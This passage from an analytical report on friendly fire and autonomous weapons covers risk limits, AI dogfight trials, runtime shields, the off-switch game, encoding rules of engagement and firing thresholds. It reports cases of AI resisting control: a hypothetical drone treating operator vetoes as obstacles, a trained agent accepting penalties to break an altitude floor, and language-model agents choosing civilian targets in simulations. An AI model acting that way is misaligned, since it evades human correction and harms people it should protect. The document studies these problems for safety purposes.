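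The 0.01 limit forbids all three options in both cases. A hard limit therefore needs a fallback for when no option satisfies it, and holding fire is a poor fallback here because it is the most dangerous option. So a designer can do little with "safety first" until someone decides whose deaths count and whether to include deaths the weapon fails to prevent. The previous section covers the ethics of that decision.

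### Small risks over many attacks

A 1 percent limit sounds strict, but it applies to each attack. If every attack carries exactly that risk and the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one such harm in 100 attacks is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63 percent. Checking first every time, at 0.005 per attack, brings it down to about 39 percent. To keep the chance at 1 percent for the whole campaign, each attack would have to carry a risk of about 0.0001, and checking first is 50 times too dangerous for that.

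The attacks may not be independent. If the errors come from a software fault shared by every drone, more campaigns will pass without any harm, but those that cause harm will cause a lot of it. The expected number of incidents is still one per 100 attacks.

Limits should therefore specify whether they apply to an attack, a mission or a campaign. But under a campaign limit, a unit that has used up its allowance would have to stop attacking or ask for more, and a unit that has been lucky could take larger risks with the next friendly patrol it meets. It seems best to limit both the risk in each attack, so that no patrol bears an unusual risk, and the total for the campaign, so that commanders know how many friendly deaths they are planning for.

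### DARPA's dogfights

In August 2020, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ended its AlphaDogfight Trials with a simulated gun fight between an AI from Heron Systems and an experienced F-16 pilot with the callsign "Banger". The AI won all five rounds, partly because it did not follow rules that bind human pilots.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that Air Force instructions for practice fights forbid pilots from passing within 500 feet of each other and limit the angle at which they may fire. The AI did not have to follow those rules, which helped it win. It took shots while the two aircraft flew towards each other at speed, which pilot training bans because of the risk of a collision, according to War on the Rocks' *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023).

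The AI broke no rule of the contest, and a head-on pass might be a sensible tactic for an uncrewed aircraft in a real war. But the behaviour alone doesn't show whether the designers chose to leave out the rule against such passes or forgot to include it.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the runner-up in the trials, an agent from Lockheed Martin. The agent had three separately trained tactics and a selector that switched between them ten times a second. Each part learned from a weighted sum of rewards and penalties. The two shooting tactics earned reward for pointing at the opponent and for reaching a firing position, and lost it when the opponent reached a firing position or when they flew too low. Their reward did not depend on the direction of approach, so, as Pope and colleagues write, they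 "learn to attack from all sides, including head on". It also had no term for flying too close to the other aircraft.

The altitude rule illustrates the difference between a limit and a penalty. In the contest, an aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost the round. In training, the team represented this floor partly with a penalty that was negligible at 1,500 feet and reached nearly its full 4 points at 1,200. But the selector could earn up to about 5 points at each step for holding the opponent in its gunsight. It could therefore gain more from a low shot than it lost to the penalty, at least until the aircraft hit the floor and forfeited any later reward. Violations still occurred despite the penalty, and one training opponent forced so many that the team concluded it needed a tactic better suited to low altitude.

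These results do not carry over directly to real aircraft. The simulator gave each agent the opponent's exact position, with no sensor noise. Verdict quotes the programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Dan Javorsek, warning that the winning AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artefact".

DARPA then moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI can fly with safety pilots on board. The simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the team added them before live flight. Starting in late 2022, the AI flew 21 missions before its first dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. The dogfights often brought the aircraft within 2,000 feet of each other. According to DARPA's *ACE* page on the wider Air Combat Evolution programme, the flights continued in 2024.

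Breaking Defense describes a team that worked to encode safety algorithms for the AI pilot and sometimes changed the flight software within a day. The safety pilots could switch the AI off, but they never had to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports DARPA's claim that the AI never violated the training rules, which codify safety and ethical norms for pilots.

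This is good evidence that engineers can make a learned pilot respect flight-safety limits in a real aircraft, although it comes from the organisations that ran the programme. It is still unclear how much the limits reduce the AI's performance in a dogfight. The 2020 AI had an advantage because it could ignore the rules, but the military has classified who won the 2023 dogfights. The AI also did not have to work out whether the other aircraft was friendly, which is the hard part of avoiding friendly fire.

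### Runtime shields and ground collision avoidance

A designer can also leave the learned software unchanged and put a separate program, called a runtime shield, between it and the controls. The shield checks each proposed action and substitutes a backup action for any that would take the system outside a set of states that engineers have verified as safe. Aviation engineers use the broader term run-time assurance.

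The safe set has to be smaller than the set of states where nothing has gone wrong yet. An aircraft diving steeply at 1,100 feet is still above a 1,000-foot floor, but may no longer be able to pull up in time, so the safe set has to account for speed and dive angle as well as height. From every state in the set, at least one available action must lead to another state in the set. If that holds, and the shield's model of the aircraft is accurate, the software behind the shield can propose any action without causing the aircraft to break the limit.

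The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 works in much this way, although it usually guards against a human pilot's mistakes. It uses terrain data and the aircraft's position and velocity to predict a crash. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

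Its three main requirements have an order of priority. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents an effort to build open-source versions, gives them as follows:

- Do no harm. If the system cannot verify its sensor readings, it switches itself off, because a mistaken manoeuvre could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground.
- Do not interfere. It stays out of the way unless a collision is imminent.
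- Avoid ground collisions.

Preventing crashes ranks last among the system's priorities, even though it is the system's only purpose, because pilots turn off systems that keep interrupting them, and a system that is off can't prevent a crash. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the developers quickly concluded that it had to be "nuisance free". They also designed it not to interfere with low-level flight or strafing, in which pilots deliberately dive towards the ground, according to Airforce Technology.

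The ordering cannot be mathematically strict. Any automatic manoeuvre has some small chance of causing a crash, so a system that put "do no harm" strictly first would never act. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) acknowledge in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* that every safety system of this kind has a non-zero probability of causing harm. Their report, which the Federal Aviation Administration sponsored but has not adopted as policy, proposes weighing that probability against the deaths that the system would prevent. In practice, then, the first two requirements work as limits with a little slack.

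LeClair and colleagues also drew on a 53-sortie trial of a version for light aircraft. This version avoided terrain in re-creations of real accidents and rarely interfered with normal flying, but its software had critical deficiencies. Because a shield can fail, their proposed design keeps it separate from the autopilot, which executes only normal manoeuvres whatever the shield commands. The pilot can always disconnect it.

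One lesson from the F-16 seems to apply to a shield against friendly fire, namely that commanders are likely to switch off a check that blocks too many good attacks. But the case for ranking non-interference above protection is weaker for a weapon. An F-16 pilot who accepts slightly less protection in return for fewer interruptions takes most of the risk himself, whereas with a weapon the risk falls on the patrol, which has not been consulted.

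The ground is also unusually easy to avoid, because it stays where the map shows it. A friendly patrol moves, and the shield's latest report of its position may be an hour old. The formal guarantee covers only the positions in the shield's data, so a shield can work perfectly and still let a drone kill soldiers whose recorded position is wrong. Pulling up is also nearly always safe for an aircraft about to hit a hill, but breaking off an attack may leave an enemy gun firing.

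### When a machine gains by deferring to a person

A person who knows more should be able to stop software whose data may be wrong. Hamilton's imaginary drone treated the operator's vetoes only as obstacles because each one lowered its score. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a machine would do better by leaving its off switch alone.

In their game, a robot is considering an action but is uncertain of its value to a human, U. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to maximise U, so unlike Hamilton's drone, it has no separate score.

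Suppose a drone estimates an 80 percent chance that a strike is worth 10 points to the commander and a 20 percent chance that it is worth −30, because the patrol is still there. Striking at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, which is 2. If the commander knows where the patrol is and always decides correctly, the strike goes ahead only when it is worth 10 points, so deferring to the commander has an expected value of 0.8 × 10, which is 8, or 6 points more than striking at once.

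Real commanders make mistakes. If this one decides correctly with probability *q*, waiting has an expected value of 8q − 6(1 − q), which is higher than that of striking at once when *q* is above about 57 percent. If the drone instead estimates only a 1 percent chance that the patrol is there, the commander must be right more than 97 percent of the time for waiting to be better. And if the drone assigns a probability of 1 to the strike being good, waiting has no expected benefit even with a perfect commander, and any chance of error makes it worse than striking at once.

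Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. With a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad. For a fallible human, they assume that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The robot then does better by deferring exactly when

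σ² · E[π′(U)] > |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action of value U go ahead. Its slope, π′(U), measures how strongly the human's decision responds to whether the action is good. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is uncertain and the human has good judgement. It has less reason to defer when it strongly expects the action to be good or bad and the human overrides it often. The paper's example of a machine that should not defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, since nobody would want the toddler to be able to switch it off.

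In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a later version of the game, the human first communicates a preference, which the robot uses to estimate what the human values. The conclusion is similar: the robot never disables its switch when the human is fully rational, but when the human's rationality is limited, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch alone. The practical advice is to avoid learning methods that give estimates without a measure of their uncertainty.

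Designers cannot simply make a weapon as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports, and that adding more uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has many options to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off, in which too little uncertainty gives a robot less reason to obey a human it thinks irrational, while too much leaves it of little use.

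The human is also the robot's only source of information about U in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might gain by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding for itself. This limitation matters for a military drone, which has cameras and other sensors. The result also assumes an ideal agent that pursues the human's interests and calculates correctly, so it is not evidence that a system trained to collect points will behave this way. A later section reports what current language models do.

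For these reasons, a stop command should work whether or not the drone calculates that obeying is worthwhile. A hard-wired stop that the software cannot alter protects people even when the software is overconfident. The theorem is more useful for deciding when a drone should pause and ask a question without being told to.

The basic game also has no penalty for waiting, but at the river a delay would harm the people on the crossing. If that harm exceeds 6 points, the drone in the first example does better by striking at once, even if the commander would have answered perfectly. If jamming has cut the link, the commander cannot answer, so what the drone should do depends on the orders it received before it lost contact.

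## Turning rules of engagement into checks a machine can run

The river drone's orders include its rules of engagement (ROE). Commanders write ROE for people, who can often guess the intent behind a badly worded rule. A program needs each rule written as a condition it can test.

### What ROE contain

Armed forces usually classify the ROE for real operations, so public knowledge comes from handbooks and from the parts of standing rules that governments release. The base document in the United States is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005), and Just Security explains that orders for particular theatres still derive from it. Much of it is secret, but the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for US military lawyers, gives the unclassified definitions.

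Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009), in the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement*, show what individual rules look like. They wrote a menu of numbered rules with blanks, so that any country or coalition could pick the ones it needed and fill in the details. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* is a guide of the same kind. A set of ROE drawn from the Sanremo menu might cover:

- Targets. Rule 30 A allows attacks on declared hostile forces and other military objectives within a named area.
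- Places and times. Rules can bar entry to an area or set a minimum distance from another force, and a commander can approve an action for a limited period.
- Weapons and methods. Artillery fire that nobody can see land needs a rule of its own.
- Identification. Drafters can insist that somebody sees the target, or require a certain number of other means, such as thermal imaging, flight path and identification friend or foe (IFF).
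- Approval. A commander can "retain" a rule, in which case nobody may use it until he activates it.

The Sanremo menu and the US rules differ on actions that the ROE do not mention. Under the Sanremo approach, commanders must assume that they have no authority for such actions beyond self-defence. US commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic unless a measure restricts it or it needs approval from the top. If two drones carried the same list of rules but different defaults, one would hold fire and the other would attack wherever the list had a gap.

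In the US system, mission ROE never take away a unit commander's right and duty to defend the unit, though commanders may limit how individual members defend themselves. Either a hostile act or hostile intent triggers the right. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against US forces or people they are protecting, including force that obstructs their mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. According to the *Operational Law Handbook*, "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and people at any level may judge whether force is imminent from all the facts they know at the time.

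Once the proper authority declares a force hostile, troops may attack anyone who belongs to it without first observing either trigger, unless that person is surrendering or is too sick or badly wounded to fight.

A list of declared enemies is much easier to program than a test for hostile intent. Cole and colleagues give possible signs of hostile intent, such as aiming a weapon, flying an attack profile or ignoring a radio query, but warn that no checklist can determine it conclusively. For example, an airliner may ignore a query because its radio is broken.

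### Weapons control status

Air defence units also operate under a weapons control status, a standing order with three settings:

- Weapons hold: fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.
- Weapons tight: fire only at objects that the crew has identified as hostile.
- Weapons free: fire at any object that the crew has not identified as friendly.

In software, this is a single variable that selects the firing condition. If H stands for "identified as hostile" and F for "identified as friendly", weapons tight requires H, while weapons free requires only not-F. The two settings give the same answer for anything the crew has correctly placed in either group. They give opposite answers for everything it has not identified, which may include a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. (The next section covers identification errors.)

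Taken alone, the weapons-free rule would also allow fire on an airliner, because an airliner is not a friendly military aircraft. Crews know that the law and the rest of the ROE still apply, but a programmer has to add them to the check as further conditions.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Around 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech built a prototype that checks a robot's proposed attacks against the law of war and the ROE. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that people generally credit the group with the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning. The team called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It acts as a runtime shield for attacks and works in five steps:

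1. Evidence comes in. The governor turns data from sensors, the mission file and outside intelligence into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is close to a hospital". Each identification has a level of certainty, which must reach a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. The governor tests the prohibitions. If any active prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
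3. It looks for an obligation. At least one active rule must require the attack, for example a rule that the robot must engage enemy convoys. Without one, the robot holds fire and continues its mission.
4. It compares expected harm with military value. The governor searches for the form of attack that would do the least collateral damage, then looks up how much damage a target of that value can justify.
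5. It allows the attack, alters it or refuses it. After a refusal, it reports which rule was responsible, so that the operator or the planning software can try something else.

As a logical rule, the governor lets the robot fire only if

A ∧ (λ ≥ τ) ∧ (∀c ∈ C_forbid: ¬c) ∧ (∃c ∈ C_oblige: c) ∧ (h ≤ L(m))

Here A means that a person has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. λ is the certainty of the identification, and τ is its threshold. Every prohibition in the set C_forbid must be false, and at least one obligation in C_oblige must be true. h is the lowest expected harm the search has found, and L(m) is the most harm the designers allow for a target of military value m.

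Unlike the prohibitions, which are hard limits, the last condition weighs collateral damage against the target's value. In the prototype's table, a target of value 1 justifies no collateral damage, values 3 and 4 justify a medium amount, and value 5 justifies "high" damage. The team made up these settings for the demonstration. The harm estimate combines friendly casualties, civilian casualties and damaged buildings. A designer who wanted a hard limit to protect the patrol would therefore have to write it as a prohibition.

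The obligation step is stricter than ordinary ROE, which mostly permit attacks without requiring them. Cole and colleagues write that ROE do not assign missions or tasks, so many of the obligations would have to come from operation orders. The step is still useful, since it prevents the robot from firing merely because its rules have a gap.

#### What the demonstrations tested

The team ran the governor in a simulator, on a drone whose control software tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. They were inside the permitted area, but the governor blocked the attack because it treated the cemetery as a protected cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found an attack that spared both buildings but might have killed the people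 in the taxi.

These runs show that the logic did what its programmers intended in two scenarios, but not that a robot could supply it with accurate facts. The team assumed that machines would eventually identify targets accurately in war, and used hypothetical figures for the effects of weapons. Neither scenario included a surrender, a friendly patrol or a mistaken identification. The design does reclassify surrendered and wounded enemies as noncombatants, but something else has to detect the surrender.

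*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes this objection. Even people struggle to tell fighters without uniforms from civilians, and a governor needs that distinction before it can apply any rule. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) goes further, stating that no known ethical governor could perform the inference needed to assess proportionality. The prototype's proportionality step doesn't contradict this, because it only compares an estimate with a limit that people chose earlier, and most of the legal judgement goes into choosing that limit.

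Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in a longer report that Schneier quotes in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*. Arkin also told Hyman, a technology writer, that he did not know whether the Department of Defense intended to use the design.

### One card as six checks

Soldiers often carry a card that summarises their ROE. An invented card for the drone at the river might become the six checks below, which the drone runs at 05:40.

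| Check | What the drone finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target between the river and the ridge road? | The gun is 400 metres inside the boundary | Pass |
| Is the time between 04:00 and 06:00? | 05:40 | Pass |
| Is the target at least 300 metres from every site on the no-strike list? | The nearest, a clinic, is 900 metres away | Pass |
| Do two different sensors identify the target as artillery? | The thermal camera and the radar track of its shells agree | Pass |
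| Is the area within 500 metres free of friendly position reports from the last 15 minutes? | No such reports | Pass |
| Is the expected number of civilian deaths zero? | No civilians detected | Pass |

The drone attacks and kills the patrol. The patrol last reported its position 70 minutes ago, from 200 metres away, and jamming has blocked its radio since. The fifth check treats the lack of a recent report as if it meant the patrol had left. The sixth has a similar flaw, which affects the farmer, whom no sensor has detected.

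The usual fix is to let a check return "unknown" as well as true or false. Somebody then has to decide whether the drone may attack when a check returns "unknown". If it may not, the drone spares the patrol, but the gun also keeps shelling the crossing even when the patrol has safely left. Under heavy jamming the fifth check may nearly always return "unknown", and the card would then forbid nearly every attack. The drone can refer unknowns to the commander only when the communications link is working.

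The card's six checks also don't test for surrender, a gap that better data would not fix. If the gun's crew stopped firing and hung a white sheet from the barrel, all six checks would still pass. Cole and colleagues put the ban on attacking people who surrender in a code of conduct on the back of their model card for armed conflict, so a programmer who encoded only the front would leave it out.

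### Which rules encode well

| Rule | What the program must know | How well it encodes |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and times | Positions and the time | Well, while navigation works |
| No-strike list | Coordinates of the listed sites | Well for listed sites, but not for a clinic that opened last week |
| Approval by a named commander | Whether a valid approval is in force | Well, while the link works |
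| Required means of identification | Which sensors agree | Partly, since two sensors can agree and both be wrong |
| A numerical limit on civilian deaths | Who is present, including people out of sight | Partly, since the comparison is easy and the estimate is not |
| Surrender | What a gesture means and whether it is genuine | Badly |
| Hostile intent | What another person is able and about to do | Badly |
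| Proportionality | Expected harm, expected advantage and what would be excessive | Badly |

Writing a rule as a flowchart does not make it easier to encode. Cole and colleagues provide an 11-step targeting checklist that looks almost like a program, with yes-or-no questions, jumps between steps and a loop back to the start for a new target. A computer could look up whether the ROE authorise the attack and whether the target is on a no-strike list. But under the checklist, the attacker must also determine whether the target contributes effectively to enemy military action, whether they have taken all feasible precautions and whether civilian harm would be excessive. After completing these checks, the attacker must keep monitoring and reassess if circumstances change.

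Self-defence complicates rules that can be encoded well, such as boundaries and time limits. If a drone may break these rules in self-defence, one wrong judgement about hostile intent can lead it to break both. Without a self-defence exception, the drone could be unable to protect nearby troops.

### Logics for obligation and time

Later researchers wanted to prove that a machine would follow its rules, rather than test it in a few scenarios, so they wrote the rules in formal logic.

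Deontic logic has operators for what an agent must do, O(*a*); may do, P(*a*); and must not do, F(*a*). In the standard version, F(*a*) means the same as O(¬*a*), an obligation not to do *a*, and P(*a*) means only that no such obligation exists. This weak form of permission suits the general US default, but the Sanremo approach requires a stronger form that somebody has explicitly granted.

Temporal logic describes the order of events. A programmer might write "do not attack until the commander approves" as

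¬attack W approved

where W, "weak until", means that the left side must hold unless and until the right side becomes true. The formula looks right, but it places no restriction on anything after the first approval. A drone could therefore attack after the commander had changed his mind. A better version is

G(attack → approval in force)

where G means "at every moment". A model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a model of the system, can confirm that the drone obeys either formula. It cannot work out which of them the commander wanted.

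*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) discusses this kind of verification for ethical constraints on robots, including limits on which plans an autonomous vehicle may select. Much of the later work is civilian. Arkin's group rebuilt its governor to monitor interactions between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combines a continuous risk estimate with a symbolic rule check, for robots that handle objects.

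Checking actions one at a time can also miss a pattern. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) points out that earlier governors judge single actions or short plans, and proposes a running total of how far a machine has deviated from acceptable behaviour. For an armed drone, this total might reveal that it stays just inside every limit on every attack.

ROE can be written in a structured form from the start. The Sanremo menu is already close to machine-readable, since each rule has a number, a permission or prohibition, and often blanks for an area, a list or a name. Arkin's team stored each rule in a similar record, which held its type and source, a plain English description, a switch to activate it and a logical formula. A lawyer could review the description, but the governor runs on the formula, so someone has to check that the two agree.

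### Language models that read the rules

Large language models can process ROE written in ordinary language. A model might translate the rules into formulas for a lawyer to check, or judge for itself whether a proposed attack complies. Recent studies mostly examine the models' own decisions.

*WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios and scored how well their answers complied with the law of war. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 92.0 percent. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a portable device, scored 31.0 percent. The smaller model's score matters for the river case because a drone that has lost its link can use only the model it carries.

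Models that were better at identifying the legal constraints in a scenario also complied with them more often, so overlooked rules may cause many of the failures. The most advanced models still sometimes misjudged proportionality when they had to balance several military objectives. How often a model refused military questions did not predict how lawful its answers were. For example, the closed commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, which probably reflects their makers' policies on the subject more than the models' ability to apply the law.

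*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 as agents in 90 multi-turn simulated crises across three regions. It measured how often they chose civilian or dual-use targets and how many noncombatant casualties they accepted. All three models targeted civilian objects, at rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. The models were off-the-shelf and chose the targets themselves, so these rates do not show how well they would vet an attack someone else proposed. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), another military benchmark, cites a Marine Corps training text on the law of war and rules of engagement among its sources.

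If *WARBENCH*'s compliance score is roughly the share of scenarios a model handled lawfully, the best model got about 11 of the 136 wrong. A model with that error rate could be useful in a tool that flags problems for a military lawyer. It is not good enough for a final check that nobody reviews, especially since some of the errors are about proportionality, which the older logical methods cannot handle either.

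### Conflicts, changes and coalitions

Rules can conflict even when one team writes all of them. The handbook by Cole and colleagues gives a sample order for ships enforcing UN sanctions. Rule 20 C allows deadly force to accomplish the mission, and the handbook explains that permission for deadly force includes all lesser force that the law allows. But the order also reserves rule 24 B, on disabling fire, for the operation's commander. A captain who wants to shoot at a smuggler's rudder seems to have permission under 20 C but also to need the commander's approval under 24 B.

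Most officers would probably ask for approval, on the principle that a specific rule limits a general one. Programmers have to state that principle explicitly in software. In standard deontic logic, an obligation to do something contradicts an obligation not to do it, so a practical system needs priorities among its rules. Lawyers commonly prefer the specific rule to the general, the later to the earlier and the higher authority's to the lower's, but these preferences can conflict. Military practice removes some of the difficulty because subordinate commanders may tighten the ROE they receive but not loosen them. A program can check that every action a subordinate allows is also on the superior's list of allowed actions.

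ROE also change mid-mission. Cole and colleagues recommend numbered messages that each contain the complete current list, so that a commander needs only the latest. This suits software, which can replace the old list instead of editing it. However, a drone that loses its link after receiving message 4 cannot detect whether anyone has sent message 5. It would help to give each list an expiry time, after which the drone would fall back on narrower rules.

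Updates can also contain mistakes. In the handbook's sample authorisation, the opening paragraph authorises rule 20 C, which was already in force, while the list of new rules contains 20 D. A staff officer would probably notice the discrepancy and ask about it. Arkin's design limits the damage from such mistakes by storing the law of war separately from the mission's ROE and requiring special two-key permission to change it, so a hasty ROE update could not delete the ban on attacking hospitals.

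In a coalition, each country has its own rules. Cole and colleagues suggest a matrix that shows what each partner may do. In their example of four countries at sea, only one may board a ship, and one may not even fire warning shots. If a shared system allowed only what all four countries allow, the only action left in the matrix would be defending one another's units, and one country would still need permission from higher authority for that. The handbook advises against settling for the lowest common denominator. Alternatively, the software could identify whose forces are acting and apply that country's column, but this becomes awkward when one country's drone acts on another's targeting data.

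Partners disagree about self-defence too. US forces in a coalition always keep their own right of unit self-defence. Most European countries base soldiers' self-defence on domestic law and define it narrowly, which can limit their response to ambiguous or indirect threats (Gaston, 2017). Extra ROE on hostile acts and hostile intent could have filled part of that gap in Afghanistan, but policy or tactical restrictions often made them unavailable. Two allied drones could therefore produce different answers about the same man with a rifle, even if both were working correctly.

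### How much to encode

Arkin argues for encoding the rules because soldiers already find it hard to identify legitimate targets in the confusion of battle. He expects that robots may eventually do better, which would reduce civilian casualties, but he did not test this forecast with his governor. A more modest argument, which does not depend on the forecast, is that encoded rules stay the same when a crew is tired or angry, and that writing them forces commanders to settle some questions before anyone is under fire.

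The main objection is that ROE depend on the reader's judgement. Cole and colleagues leave the tactical use of approved ROE to "command judgment", and the US definition of imminence relies on someone weighing all the known circumstances. Carswell, a former military lawyer who worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross, notes that the law is not easy to translate into coherent guidance and ROE. Soldiers can ask what an unclear rule means, but once a programmer has turned it into a formula, the people who rely on the formula may not know that the rule could be read differently.

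This objection seems right about hostile intent, surrender and proportionality, where passing a set of checks should not count as permission to attack. It applies much less to boundaries, approvals and no-strike lists, which can block an attack without settling whether it would otherwise be lawful. Blocking has a downside at the river, but commanders can estimate it when they set the limits.

A person judges proportionality before launch. The software can then check whether the facts behind that judgement still hold, such as whether the gun is still firing and whether more people have gathered near it. It will miss any change that nobody listed in advance.

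## Identifying friendly forces and deciding when to fire

Better identification might have kept the drone at the river from killing the patrol. But every method of identifying friendly forces misses some of them, so somebody also has to decide how certain an identification must be before a crew or a program fires.

### How forces recognise their own side

Air defence crews use sensors to detect and follow moving objects, called tracks. Identification friend or foe (IFF) uses coded radio messages to sort these tracks. According to Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, an interrogator on the ground or in the air sends an encrypted request, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with its encoded identity and position. Modern military transponders ignore requests without a valid code, because an enemy who could trigger replies could use them to find the aircraft.

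A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply does not show that it is hostile. The transponder may be broken or switched off, or the crew may have loaded the wrong day's code. Suppose a radar follows 980 friendly aircraft and 20 hostile ones, and 95 percent of the friendly aircraft reply. The other 49 and the 20 hostile aircraft are silent, so a silent track is more likely to be friendly than hostile. Airliners don't answer the encrypted question either, so including them would make a silent track even less likely to be hostile.

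Infantry often carry no identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder. The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-01.81* (2023), a manual on defence against drones, warns that many friendly drones also lack IFF and look similar or identical to the enemy's. If nothing friendly in an area can reply to an IFF signal, the crew learns nothing from the lack of a reply.

Units can also report their own positions to a shared map. This works for soldiers as well as aircraft, but only while their radios work and they know where they are. Jamming can interrupt both radio contact and satellite navigation. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes drones that instead find their position by comparing the view from a downward-facing camera with stored satellite images. The people firing also need to see the map. According to the Army manual, smaller units without the right command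 systems cannot keep a current picture of friendly aircraft and depend on what higher headquarters send them.

A third method relies on location and timing. Commanders set corridors, heights and times for friendly flights, and draw boundaries that show each unit where it may fire freely and where it must check with a neighbouring unit first. The aircraft need no special equipment, but the method fails if a plan changes and nobody tells the gunners.

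A weapon can also rely on location alone, without recognising its targets. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing New Scientist, reports that a Ukrainian drone maker has confirmed a one-off test near Bakhmut two years earlier. Ten autonomous quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. This approach protects friendly troops only if none are in the area, and it gives civilians no protection.

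Finally, people or software can classify a track from its radar return, its flight path or an image. The other three methods mainly identify friends, whereas classification can provide positive evidence that a track is hostile. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) calls for crews to combine data from all available sensors, and urges "great caution" with autonomous combat identification in air defence, to prevent friendly fire.

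### Why a 99 percent classifier is often wrong

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 tracks are hostile. A classifier catches 99 percent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. On average it flags 19.8 hostile tracks and 9.8 others, so a third of its flags are wrong. As a formula, the probability that a flagged track is hostile is

(0.99 × 0.02) ÷ (0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98) ≈ 0.67

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this classifier as 99 percent accurate, but its flags are unreliable. The other tracks outnumber the hostile ones 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

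The share of flags that are wrong depends on the base rate, which is the share of tracks that are hostile. In a massed attack with 500 hostile tracks among the 1,000, only 1 percent of the flags would be wrong. On a quiet day with two hostile tracks, 83 percent would be wrong. A classifier could therefore do well in an exercise full of simulated attackers and still be wrong about most of the tracks it flags on a routine patrol, even if neither the software nor the aircraft had changed.

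### The firing threshold

Whether a crew should fire at a track that is 67 percent likely to be hostile depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the track is hostile, F the loss from hitting a friend, and M the loss from holding fire against a real attacker. Firing has an expected loss of (1 − p)·F. Holding fire has an expected loss of p·M. Firing is better when

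(1 − p)·F < p·M

which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. But suppose a ship with 300 people aboard detects an aircraft carrying two. If the crew counts only lives and assumes that a real attacker would kill everyone on the ship, the threshold is 2 ÷ 302, or about 0.7 percent. In the example above, 2 percent of the 1,000 tracks were hostile, so a crew that followed the formula would fire at all of them before the classifier had examined any.

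Force protection can cause friendly fire in this way even when no one is careless or undervalues the pilots. The formula gives pilots' and sailors' lives equal weight but still permits the crew to shoot down up to 150 friendly aircraft for each attacker it stops, because 150 aircraft with two people each carry as many people as the ship, which has 300 aboard.

The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change:

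| Situation, counting only lives | F | M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship with 300 aboard, two-seat aircraft | 2 | 300 | 0.7% |
| Same ship, if an attack would kill 10 people on average | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| Same ship, airliner carrying 200 | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| Uncrewed escort with nobody depending on it, two-seat aircraft | 2 | 0 | 100%, so it never fires |
| Soldier facing a small drone | 0 | 1 | 0%, so he always fires |

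The second row is more realistic than the first, because an attacker may miss and a ship has other defences. The last two rows show the limits of counting only lives, because an escort has some value, and so does a friendly drone, especially if it was on its way to help another unit.

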